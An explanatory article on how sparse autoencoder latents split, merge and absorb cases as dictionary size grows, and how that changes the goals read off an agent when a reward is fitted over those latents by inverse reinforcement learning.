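# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the granularity at which an agent's goal is read

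## Sparse autoencoders and reward functions fitted over their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents that activity using a few active units, called latents, from a long list. Many latents respond to something a person can put into words, such as ethical language in a chatbot's answer or a robot's gripper being about to close. Researchers first used SAEs to study language models. More recently, they have used latents as inputs to reward functions, which describe numerically what an agent pursues or what a person prefers. Researchers choose the number of latents before training the SAE, so the features available for describing a goal depend partly on a setting unrelated to the agent.

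### From activations to latents

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a vector of numbers, the layer's activation. The individual coordinates of this vector, called neurons, are often hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

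The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and a reading along one of these picks up traces of others. When features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input, this interference is rare and a nonlinear readout can suppress most of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout through a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

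An SAE tries to undo the packing. It has an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent is on, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the latents:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $d_i$ is that latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is active when $z_i > 0$. The number of latents, $m$, is the dictionary size, and it usually exceeds the number of coordinates in $x$ several times over. Training needs no labels. It adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make this loss small over a large collection of activations:

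$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. Without that penalty, a large dictionary could reconstruct $x$ in many uninformative ways. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain that the two terms together tend to produce readable latents because both stay small when each latent follows one quantity. Such a quantity is present in few activations, and a single direction reconstructs it wherever it appears. The loss doesn't specify how broad "one quantity" should be.

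Researchers usually fix the decoder directions $d_i$ at unit length. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every $z_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would halve the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. This choice also sets the units of any coefficient that later multiplies $z_i$.

Some SAEs limit the number of active latents directly instead of using a sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit across a whole batch, so one input may use more latents than another. In any SAE, L0 is the average number of latents active per input.

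Dictionary sizes vary widely between studies. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses only 32 latents, with an L0 of four, to study preference data, because larger values produced more redundant, less interpretable latents and hardly improved predictions. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns usefulness to the investigator. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several.

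### How a latent gets its description

Training produces a direction for each latent but no description of it. To describe a latent, a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common. Movva and colleagues gave a language model five pairs of chatbot responses on which a latent was strongly active and asked what distinguished the two responses in each pair. To check the description, they had a second model read pairs that had not been used to write it and mark which response showed the described property more. They kept the description only if those marks correlated significantly with the latent's values.

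Ahmed and colleagues instead trained SAEs on robot policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements, and wrote their list of candidate names before looking at any activations. They named a latent only if its precision and recall both passed set thresholds, first on the episodes used for selection and then on other episodes. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the named concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Together they help show how broad a latent is. For example, a latent that fires only on red gems has perfect precision for "gem" but poor recall.

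Even a good description of a latent covers only when it is active, and Shi and colleagues stress that a network need not use a feature just because someone can describe it well. They also cite evidence that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Steering, in which the experimenter holds a latent at a high value and watches what the network does, gives much better evidence for reading a goal from latents. Ahmed and colleagues did this to the robot policy OpenVLA. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, steering raised the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named way from between 0 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1. Random latents pushed equally hard did not steer the arm.

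SAE training can also include a loss tied to the agent's behaviour. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game-playing agent's SAE with an added output that predicts the agent's action scores from the latents alone. The extra loss encourages the dictionary to keep information relevant to the agent's choices, which reconstruction loss alone does not specifically favour. The evaluation compares the latents with human concepts such as which shape the agent picked and which bucket it chose.

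### A reward that is linear in latents

A reward function assigns a number to each state $s$ an agent can be in. The simplest one to build from latents is a weighted sum:

$$r(s) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(s).$$

The reward weight $w_i$ is the reward contributed per unit of latent $i$'s activity, and $z_i(s)$ is that latent's activity when the network processes state $s$. Because the reward function is linear, the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states) depends only on each latent's total activity over the trajectory: $R(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(\tau)$, where $z_i(\tau)$ is the sum of $z_i(s)$ over the states in $\tau$.

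Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the weights from behaviour, on the assumption that the agent pursues some reward. The assumption alone doesn't get very far. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, many sets of weights make the same behaviour optimal, and setting every weight to zero makes any behaviour optimal. Their remedy is a probability model that favours high-reward trajectories and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. In an environment without randomness it takes this form:

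$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')} .$$

The sum in $Z(w)$ runs over all possible trajectories. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by $e$. The investigator picks the weights that make the observed trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$ most probable, by maximising $\sum_j \left( R(\tau_j) - \log Z(w) \right)$. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out in modern notation that the gradient of this objective is the difference between how much of each feature the demonstrations contain and how much the current weights predict. If the agent visits gems more often than the model predicts, fitting raises the weight on gems, and it stops when the observed and predicted counts agree.

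Ziebart and colleagues show that a learner whose feature counts match the demonstrator's earns as much reward as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights are, as long as the true reward is linear in those features. Matching counts therefore guarantees performance but leaves open whether the fitted weights are the agent's own.

Often the data are choices between two options rather than whole trajectories. The usual tool is then the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ depends on the difference in reward:

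$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,[z_i(a) - z_i(b)]\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

With a linear reward, this is logistic regression on the differences in latent activations between the two options. A latent that is equally active in both options cancels out, so the comparison carries no information about its weight. Movva and colleagues note that if both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, a preference dataset cannot be used to measure a preference between the two.

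The maximum-entropy formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when we know the agent did either $a$ or $b$ and want the probability that it did $a$, because $Z(w)$ cancels. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR$^3$*, use the same cancellation for language models, where a sum over all possible responses is infeasible to compute. They put one response from a trained model among several from the model before that training, and fit a reward that picks out the trained model's response. With a single alternative, this is exactly Bradley–Terry. The reward they recover accounts for how training changed the model's behaviour, though they acknowledge that other rewards could account for it too.

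### Why use learned features

Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 route features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On routes held out from training, the model's top prediction shared about 79% of its distance with the driver's actual path, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The features were fairly easy to list because people know a fair amount about what drivers care about.

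*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) argues that specifying every relevant feature in advance is impossible in most real settings, and that the chosen features limit which rewards can be learned, however flexible the function fitted over them. Hand-picked features can fail even on toy problems. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) picked features by hand for three standard control tasks and refined them by trial and error. The features worked for swinging up a pendulum. But in balancing a pole on a cart, an agent trained on the resulting reward scored 93 on average, against 455 with automatically selected features and a benchmark of 500.

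A trained network may also use concepts that are not on any investigator's list. For example, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The natural reading is that it had learned "yellow" rather than "line", and an investigator whose list contained colours and shapes would fit a large weight on yellow.

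Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, as if they cared about shape after all. Their explanation is that the agents see images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find its goal through either channel, depending on the random seed used in training. On their account, agents that rely on the green channel prefer the green line, and those that rely on the red channel prefer the gem. The evidence is decent but not conclusive. An agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variance in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, and a few agents' behaviour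 had no simple explanation. If the explanation is even roughly right, the list of features should have included "bright in the green channel", which someone thinking in colours and shapes would have left out.

An SAE trained on the agent's activations may find such a concept, but it can also miss it. Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs contain latents for information that smaller ones leave out. One could also skip features and learn a reward directly from raw observations, but Bobu and colleagues note that many functions then explain the same demonstrations, and ruling them out takes a lot of varied data. Latents are a compromise because they form a finite list shaped by the network's activations, though the investigator still picks the layer, the training data and the dictionary size.

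### What the weights describe

Language-model developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a reward model to score the preferred responses higher, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. An investigator can fit a linear reward over latents at any stage of this process, and the resulting formulas look alike but describe different things depending on the stage.

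Movva and colleagues fit human preference labels, and their weights show which properties of a response correlate with annotators' choices in a given dataset. They caution that these properties may not have caused the choices. Their latents come from a commercial text-embedding model, so the argument about an agent's own concepts doesn't apply. Learned features give researchers a chance here to notice differences between responses that nobody thought to list.

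*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of latents and trains it on human choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. These weights describe the model's scores exactly but only estimate what people prefer. Beigi and colleagues derive weights for a reward network that ends in a linear layer. If the score is $v^\top x$ plus a constant, and the SAE reconstructs $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ scaled by latent activations $z_i$, then latent $i$ has weight $v^\top d_i$. This breakdown of the score is as accurate as the reconstruction.

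Training an agent on a reward doesn't ensure that it ends up pursuing that reward. In the maze, agents were rewarded for reaching a yellow line, but their behaviour suggested that they were pursuing something else. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applies IRL to language models and distinguishes the reward model used in training, the policy that training produced, and the reward recovered from the policy's outputs. Beigi and colleagues also work from samples of behaviour, without access to the original reward model. However, they train their SAE on the network that reconstructs the reward, so the latents belong to that network and may not match the concepts inside the policy.

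### One latent for gems, or one for each colour

Suppose an agent moves through a maze collecting red, blue and green gems. An investigator trains a small SAE on its activations and finds a latent that fires on gems of any colour. The investigator then fits a reward function over the SAE's latents to the agent's trajectories. The gem latent gets a sizeable positive weight, so the investigator reports that the agent wants gems. A colleague trains a larger SAE on the same activations and finds separate latents for red, blue and green gems instead of the general one, a change known as feature splitting. When the colleague fits a reward function to the same trajectories, it has a weight for each colour, and the agent appears to have three separate wants.

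The two reports describe the same agent but lead to different expectations about a yellow gem, which the agent has never met. The first suggests that the agent would go and get it, while the second has no entry for it. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs converge on a unique and complete list of basic units, so the investigators can't simply call one dictionary correct. They need some other reason to prefer one description of the agent's goal, or a way to show that both describe the same goal.

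## How one latent becomes several as the dictionary grows

The gem-collecting agent is invented, but latents also split in real networks. Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" after training SAEs of increasing size on one layer of a small language model. Similar latents appeared in clusters, which grew as the dictionary grew.

### The base64 latent

Their clearest case is base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents has a single base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string (a token is the chunk of text a language model reads in one step). In the SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents together cover those tokens. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they noticed that it fires strongly on the token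 "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then decoded its top examples and found ordinary text in ASCII, the standard character code, which the top examples of the other two latents did not contain. The SAE with 16,384 latents has many more base64 latents.

At least some of these divisions match differences in what the network predicts next. The letter and digit latents both raise the probability of typical base64 continuations, but the digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Two adjacent digits would form one token, so a single-digit token never comes just before another digit. Predictions also differ between related latents outside base64. The smallest SAE has a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raises the probability of general continuations such as "theorem" and "denominator". A narrower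 related latent in the 16,384-latent SAE fires in writing about machine learning and raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues linked the latents for technical writing across their three SAEs and found that latents merged as well as divided from one size to the next. The links therefore did not form the family tree that the word "splitting" suggests, in which each narrow latent comes from a single broad one.

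### Why sparsity favours narrower latents

The loss function from the previous section is enough to produce a split. Suppose that when the agent sees a gem, the network's activation is the sum of a parent direction $p$, which is present for every gem, and a child direction $c_i$ for the gem's colour:

$$x = p + c_i .$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all these directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, that red, blue and green gems are equally common, and that the colour directions occur only with gems.

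An SAE with one latent to spare for gems does best to point it along $p$ plus the average of the three colour directions. The latent then fires on every gem but can't express the colour, and a third of the activation's squared length goes missing. With a few more latents, the SAE can remove this error in two ways. The faithful code has one latent for $p$ and one for each colour, so "gem" and "red" both fire on a red gem. The specialised code has a latent for each colour of gem, with a decoder direction that already contains the parent:

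$$\underbrace{x = 1\cdot p + 1\cdot c_{\text{red}}}_{\text{faithful}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{x = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p + c_{\text{red}}}{\sqrt{2}}}_{\text{specialised}}$$

The factors of $\sqrt{2}$ appear because decoder directions have length one.

| Latents for gems | Latents needed | Active on each gem | Total activity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
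| Faithful: "gem" plus three colours | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Specialised: one per colour of gem | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both larger codes reconstruct every gem exactly, but the specialised code has less total activity, which lowers the loss by about $0.59\lambda$ per gem. A TopK SAE doesn't penalise total activity, but the specialised code leaves one more of the $k$ active latents for something else in the scene. It also needs one fewer latent in the dictionary, so nothing in the training objective favours keeping a latent for gems in general.

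Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a version of this for one parent and one child. If the SAE moves a fraction $\delta$ of the parent direction into the child's decoder, and the parent latent fires correspondingly less on the child's inputs, reconstruction stays exact and the penalty falls. Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as $\delta$ increases. The penalty still falls if that length is fixed at one, because the total activity on a child input becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which decreases steadily from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

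Once the gem latent is gone, the broad concept remains only as a component that the three decoder directions share. This component gives any two of them a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The loss also does not determine how the specialised latents respond to a yellow gem. One possible encoder for the red-gem latent reads the red direction and gives zero on a yellow gem. Another reads the gem direction, subtracts the blue and green directions, and responds to a yellow gem as strongly as to a red one. The two encoders agree on every gem in the training data. So "red gem" may describe a latent accurately on the investigator's data and still be a poor guide to its response to a yellow gem, the case of most interest.

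The specialised code is available only if the encoder can tell the children apart. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and several latents fire together only in the region where their sides overlap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that such a combination can exactly isolate a concept only if no other input lies in the convex hull of the concept's examples, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If the activations for red gems sat in the middle of those for other gems, latents firing together could isolate the red gems but not the others. A larger dictionary therefore can't always separate a child from the rest of its parent.

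The example also assumed that colour directions occur only with gems. If the maze has red doors and red walls too, the faithful code can use its "red" latent for all of them, while the specialised code needs a latent for each combination of colour and object. A small dictionary has too few latents for this, but a large one may have enough.

None of this proves that split latents are artefacts. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, and they consider two explanations. The network may represent "the" and "physics text" separately, and the SAE may fuse them because of the penalty on activity. Or the network itself may have a direction for "the" in physics text, which would allow a sharper prediction than summing what tends to follow "the" and what tends to occur in physics. Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is true to some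 extent, and the digit latent supports this view because it matches a real difference in what comes next. But an SAE could produce latents for red, blue and green gems whether or not the agent treats them differently, as long as colour is present in the activations.

### How researchers detect a split

One common method of detecting splitting compares decoder directions across dictionary sizes. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings (vectors that summarise text) of about 425,000 scientific abstracts. Their three main SAEs have 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the latent in the smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. When several latents share a nearest neighbour, that neighbour has probably split. They call a broad latent and its narrower relatives that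 coexist in one SAE a "feature family". The number of active latents also rose with dictionary size, from 16 to 32 to 64, so size may not explain every difference between these SAEs.

This method works well in the gem example, where each specialised latent has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the broad latent it replaced. But similar decoder directions don't guarantee similar behaviour. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two SAEs can both reconstruct their input exactly and still contain a pair of latents with identical decoder directions that never fire together. Such SAEs can also contain a pair that always fires together even though its decoder directions are perpendicular.

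Comparing activity instead can miss splits, because the similarity between parent and child falls as the parent splits into more latents. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised split, in which several latents share the parent's decoder direction and divide its inputs among themselves. If a child takes over a share $s$ of the parent's mean squared activity, the similarity between the child's activity and the parent's is $\sqrt{s}$. That is 0.58 for an even three-way split and 0.32 for an even ten-way split, although the decoder similarity is 1 in both cases. A fixed threshold on activity similarity would therefore miss the splits that produce the most latents. The measure that Bricken and colleagues used avoids this problem. They computed the similarity twice, once on the tokens where the first latent fires and once on those where the second does, and kept the higher value. In the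 idealised split that value is always 1, because the parent and child have the same activity wherever the child fires.

For GPT-2 Small, the choice between decoder similarity and activation similarity seems to matter fairly little in practice. Leask and colleagues found that the two measures share 87% of their variance among pairs of latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5.

Chanin and colleagues detect splits without a second dictionary, although they need labelled inputs. They train a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses only $k$ latents, to recognise tokens that start with a given letter. They choose the latents by fitting a classifier to all of them with a penalty on large weights and keeping the $k$ with the largest weights. They score the probe by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Adding a second latent raises F1 only a little if one latent carries the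 concept, but much more if the concept has split in two, because each latent misses the cases the other covers. They count a split whenever going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents raises F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose after inspecting cases in which splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

Their example comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, F1 for the letter L rises sharply from $k=1$ to $k=2$, with one latent responding to lower-case L and the other to upper-case L. F1 for the letter N hardly changes. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested, splits were more common when L0 was lower, as the sparsity argument predicts.

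Chanin and colleagues don't regard the split in L as a defect. Both halves are easy to recognise, and which granularity is more useful depends on the task. They worry more about absorption, in which a latent that looks general fails on a few cases. The probe's main limitation is that it can only find splits in concepts someone has thought to label, and a large part of the reason for using an SAE is to find unexpected concepts.

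Probes also give some idea of how common splitting is. If growth mainly split broad concepts, the best single latent for such a concept should get steadily worse at detecting it as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues trained single-latent probes on eight datasets, including ones for text language and product-review sentiment. Accuracy varied irregularly with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets.

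### SAE stitching

That irregularity makes sense because larger dictionaries split old latents and also pick up information that smaller ones left out. The two cases call for different responses from someone reading a goal. If a red-gem latent is a piece of an old gem latent, the smaller dictionary already had an entry for those situations, but if it captures something the smaller dictionary missed, no reward function over that dictionary could have included a term for it.

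Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell these apart. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can move terms from one SAE to another trained on the same activations. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one should reduce the reconstruction error if the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacks. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the sum includes it twice and the error rises.

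They applied the method to their eight GPT-2 Small SAEs, each twice the size of the one before, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. From the smallest GPT-2 SAE to the largest, mean squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 rises only from 35 to 44. The largest has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but only nine more are active on an average token, so most of its latents must fire rarely.

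Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sort them by decoder direction. A latent of the larger SAE with direction $d_i$ counts as novel if it resembles nothing in the smaller SAE, whose directions are $d'_j$:

$$\max_j \, \cos(d_i, d'_j) < \theta .$$

Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent. They set $\theta$ to 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at which latents reduced the error when added on their own.

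A short calculation suggests why 0.7 works for GPT-2. Suppose the activation contains a piece of length $z$ along $d_i$, and the smaller SAE approximates it with one latent at an angle $\phi$ to $d_i$, firing at the best-fitting strength. The squared error is $z^2\sin^2\phi$. Adding the larger SAE's latent contributes the whole piece again, leaving a surplus with squared error $z^2\cos^2\phi$. This reduces the error only if $\phi$ exceeds 45 degrees, or equivalently if the cosine is below 0.71. The calculation doesn't explain the lower threshold for Gemma, perhaps because several of the smaller SAE's latents each cover part of the same piece.

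If this is right, "novel" means that the smaller SAE captured less than half of the latent's contribution, measured by squared length. A novel latent can therefore still come from splitting. If the colour directions in the gem example were twice as long as the gem direction, the cosine between each specialised latent and the old broad latent would drop to 0.68. Stitching would then classify all three specialised latents as novel, even though the old latent fired on every one of those gems.

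The clearest novel latent in the paper responds to the phrase "make sure". It appears in the 1,536-latent SAE, and the most similar latents in the 768-latent SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across all 657 latents they classed as novel in this pair. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

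Those 657 latents make up 43% of the larger dictionary at a threshold of 0.7. A lower threshold or another pair of SAEs could give a different share, such as one third. Shi and colleagues point out that the similarities form a continuous distribution, so the cut-off divides latents that differ only slightly. Chance differences between training runs explain only a small part of the 43%. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so only 6% would look novel because of such differences.

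The count also gives a rough idea of how much splitting took place. The larger SAE has 1,536 latents, 768 more than the smaller one, and 879 of them are reconstruction latents. If every latent in the smaller SAE has at least one counterpart among those 879, splitting accounts for only 111 of the added latents and new information for the other 657. If some have no counterpart, splitting accounts for more. Even so, at these sizes the dictionary seems to grow mainly by covering information the smaller SAE missed.

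To test reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues link each one to every latent in the smaller SAE above the threshold, then swap each linked group as a whole. In some groups, two narrower latents replace one, which is the classic split. In others, a single new latent resembles several old ones, which suggests that concepts have combined and fits the merging that Bricken and colleagues saw. Swaps almost always lower L0, because the larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents.

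Leask and colleagues report in the main text that swapping latents improves reconstruction on average, but in an appendix caption they report that swaps generally increase the error. These could both be true if a few swaps bring large gains and most bring small losses. By adding novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, and the same procedure worked for the Gemma pair.

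### Whether splitting ends

If splitting stopped at some size, an investigator could train a dictionary that large and treat its latents as the natural units for describing a goal. Bricken and colleagues made a similar conjecture, in which a network has an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters. A small SAE would cover each cluster with one latent, and an SAE of unlimited size would return the features themselves. They also allowed that, on some theories, the question of the "correct" number of features may not be well-posed.

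An example constructed by Makelov and colleagues, and discussed by Shi and colleagues, shows that extra latents can lower the loss even when there are no more features to find. The data come from two round Gaussian clouds in a 100-dimensional space, so there are only two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for every sparsity penalty up to about 7 on the grid tested. This is probably because points scatter around the centre of each cloud, and extra directions can capture some of that scatter. More data wouldn't help, because the comparison already assumes unlimited data. A lower loss from a finer dictionary therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has finer concepts.

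Makelov and colleagues also report a suspicious split in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, and the information of interest was positional, with only two possible values. The SAE spread this information over at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no discernible theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different causal roles.

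Continuous features could cause splitting on a much larger scale. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as a budget of $N$ latents to divide among features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and contributes an average loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it occurs and has $n_i$ latents, the best division solves

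$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots} \; \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

When a feature can only be present or absent, a second latent for it adds nothing. Each new latent therefore goes to the most common feature that still lacks one, and no feature splits. Under the model's assumptions, each latent serves one feature and features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. This excludes parent and child features like those in the gem example.

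The outcome changes when a feature varies continuously and so traces out a curve or surface, called a manifold, in activation space. If gems came in every hue, their colours might lie on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the latents divided it into arcs, one per latent. Adding latents shortened the arcs and kept lowering the loss slightly, until the gains ran out at dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, the gains continued to at least 10,000 latents without levelling off. An investigator who fitted a reward over such a dictionary could end up with a separate weight for every narrow band of hue.

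Tiling a common feature can also reduce an SAE's loss more than finding a rare one. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the $i$-th most common feature occurs in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that a feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents represent it. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the number of latents in the dictionary, $N$, if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all others were either present or absent, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents tiled the manifold.

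Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions, but $\alpha$ is harder to estimate. They put it at 0.5 to 0.7 because the firing rates of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. By their own formula, though, the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. They also warn that tiling and absorption may distort these firing rates, so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

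Michaud and colleagues' best evidence that splitting stops comes from manifolds whose points lie at different distances from the origin rather than on a thin shell. These manifolds are more realistic because features in real networks usually vary in intensity. On them, tiling stopped at roughly $2d$ latents for a $d$-dimensional feature, two for each dimension because a latent can't be negative. A circle of hues would then need about four latents, however large the dictionary.

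The evidence from real SAEs is mixed. Heavy tiling should produce many latents with almost identical decoder directions, but Michaud and colleagues saw few of these in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined. They looked more closely at the exceptions in one SAE and found that each was nearly identical to a latent that never fired. They saw more nearly identical latents in SAEs trained on an image model, although those could be plain duplicates. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhalla and colleagues in which five SAE architectures, trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, did level off on individual manifolds, but only with far more latents than the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. That would make splitting finite, but would leave many more latents per feature than the toy experiments predict.

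## When broad latents develop exceptions and concepts are merged

A clean split gives an investigator recognisable subtypes, such as latents for upper-case and lower-case L. Larger dictionaries often produce less tidy results. In absorption, a broad latent stops firing on some of the cases its description covers, because a narrower latent fires on them instead. A latent for female names might fire on nearly every such name but not on "Mary". In composition, one latent stands for a combination of independent concepts, such as "blue" and "square". Either can mislead someone who reads an agent's goal from latents, because each latent's description fits the inputs on which it fires.

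### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption through spelling, where the correct answer is always known. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word. A linear probe uses the whole activation and doesn't involve an SAE, unlike the k-sparse probes that detect splits. For each letter, they looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction best matched the probe.

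None of the Gemma Scope SAEs classified words by first letter as well as the probes did. In SAEs with low L0, the best latent for a letter rarely fired on words starting with other letters, but it missed many words starting with that letter. In SAEs with high L0, it missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the S probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the S latent does.

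Chanin and colleagues then ablated the latents, setting each to zero in turn. They measured how much the model still favoured S by subtracting the average logit for the other letters from the logit for S (the model's raw score for that answer). Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the S component from the "short" latent's direction, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect. The model apparently got the first letter from a component of a latent that anyone would label "the word short".

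Descriptions of a latent usually come from the inputs that activate it most, and those inputs can't reveal an exception where it doesn't activate. Exceptions can also make steering unreliable. When Chanin and colleagues turned off the latent for a word's true letter and turned on one for another letter, some words changed completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

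### Why exceptions lower the loss

In the earlier gem example, every gem had one of three colours and each colour got its own latent, so a general gem latent had no cases left to cover. Absorption occurs instead when child latents cover only some of the parent's cases and the parent latent still covers the rest.

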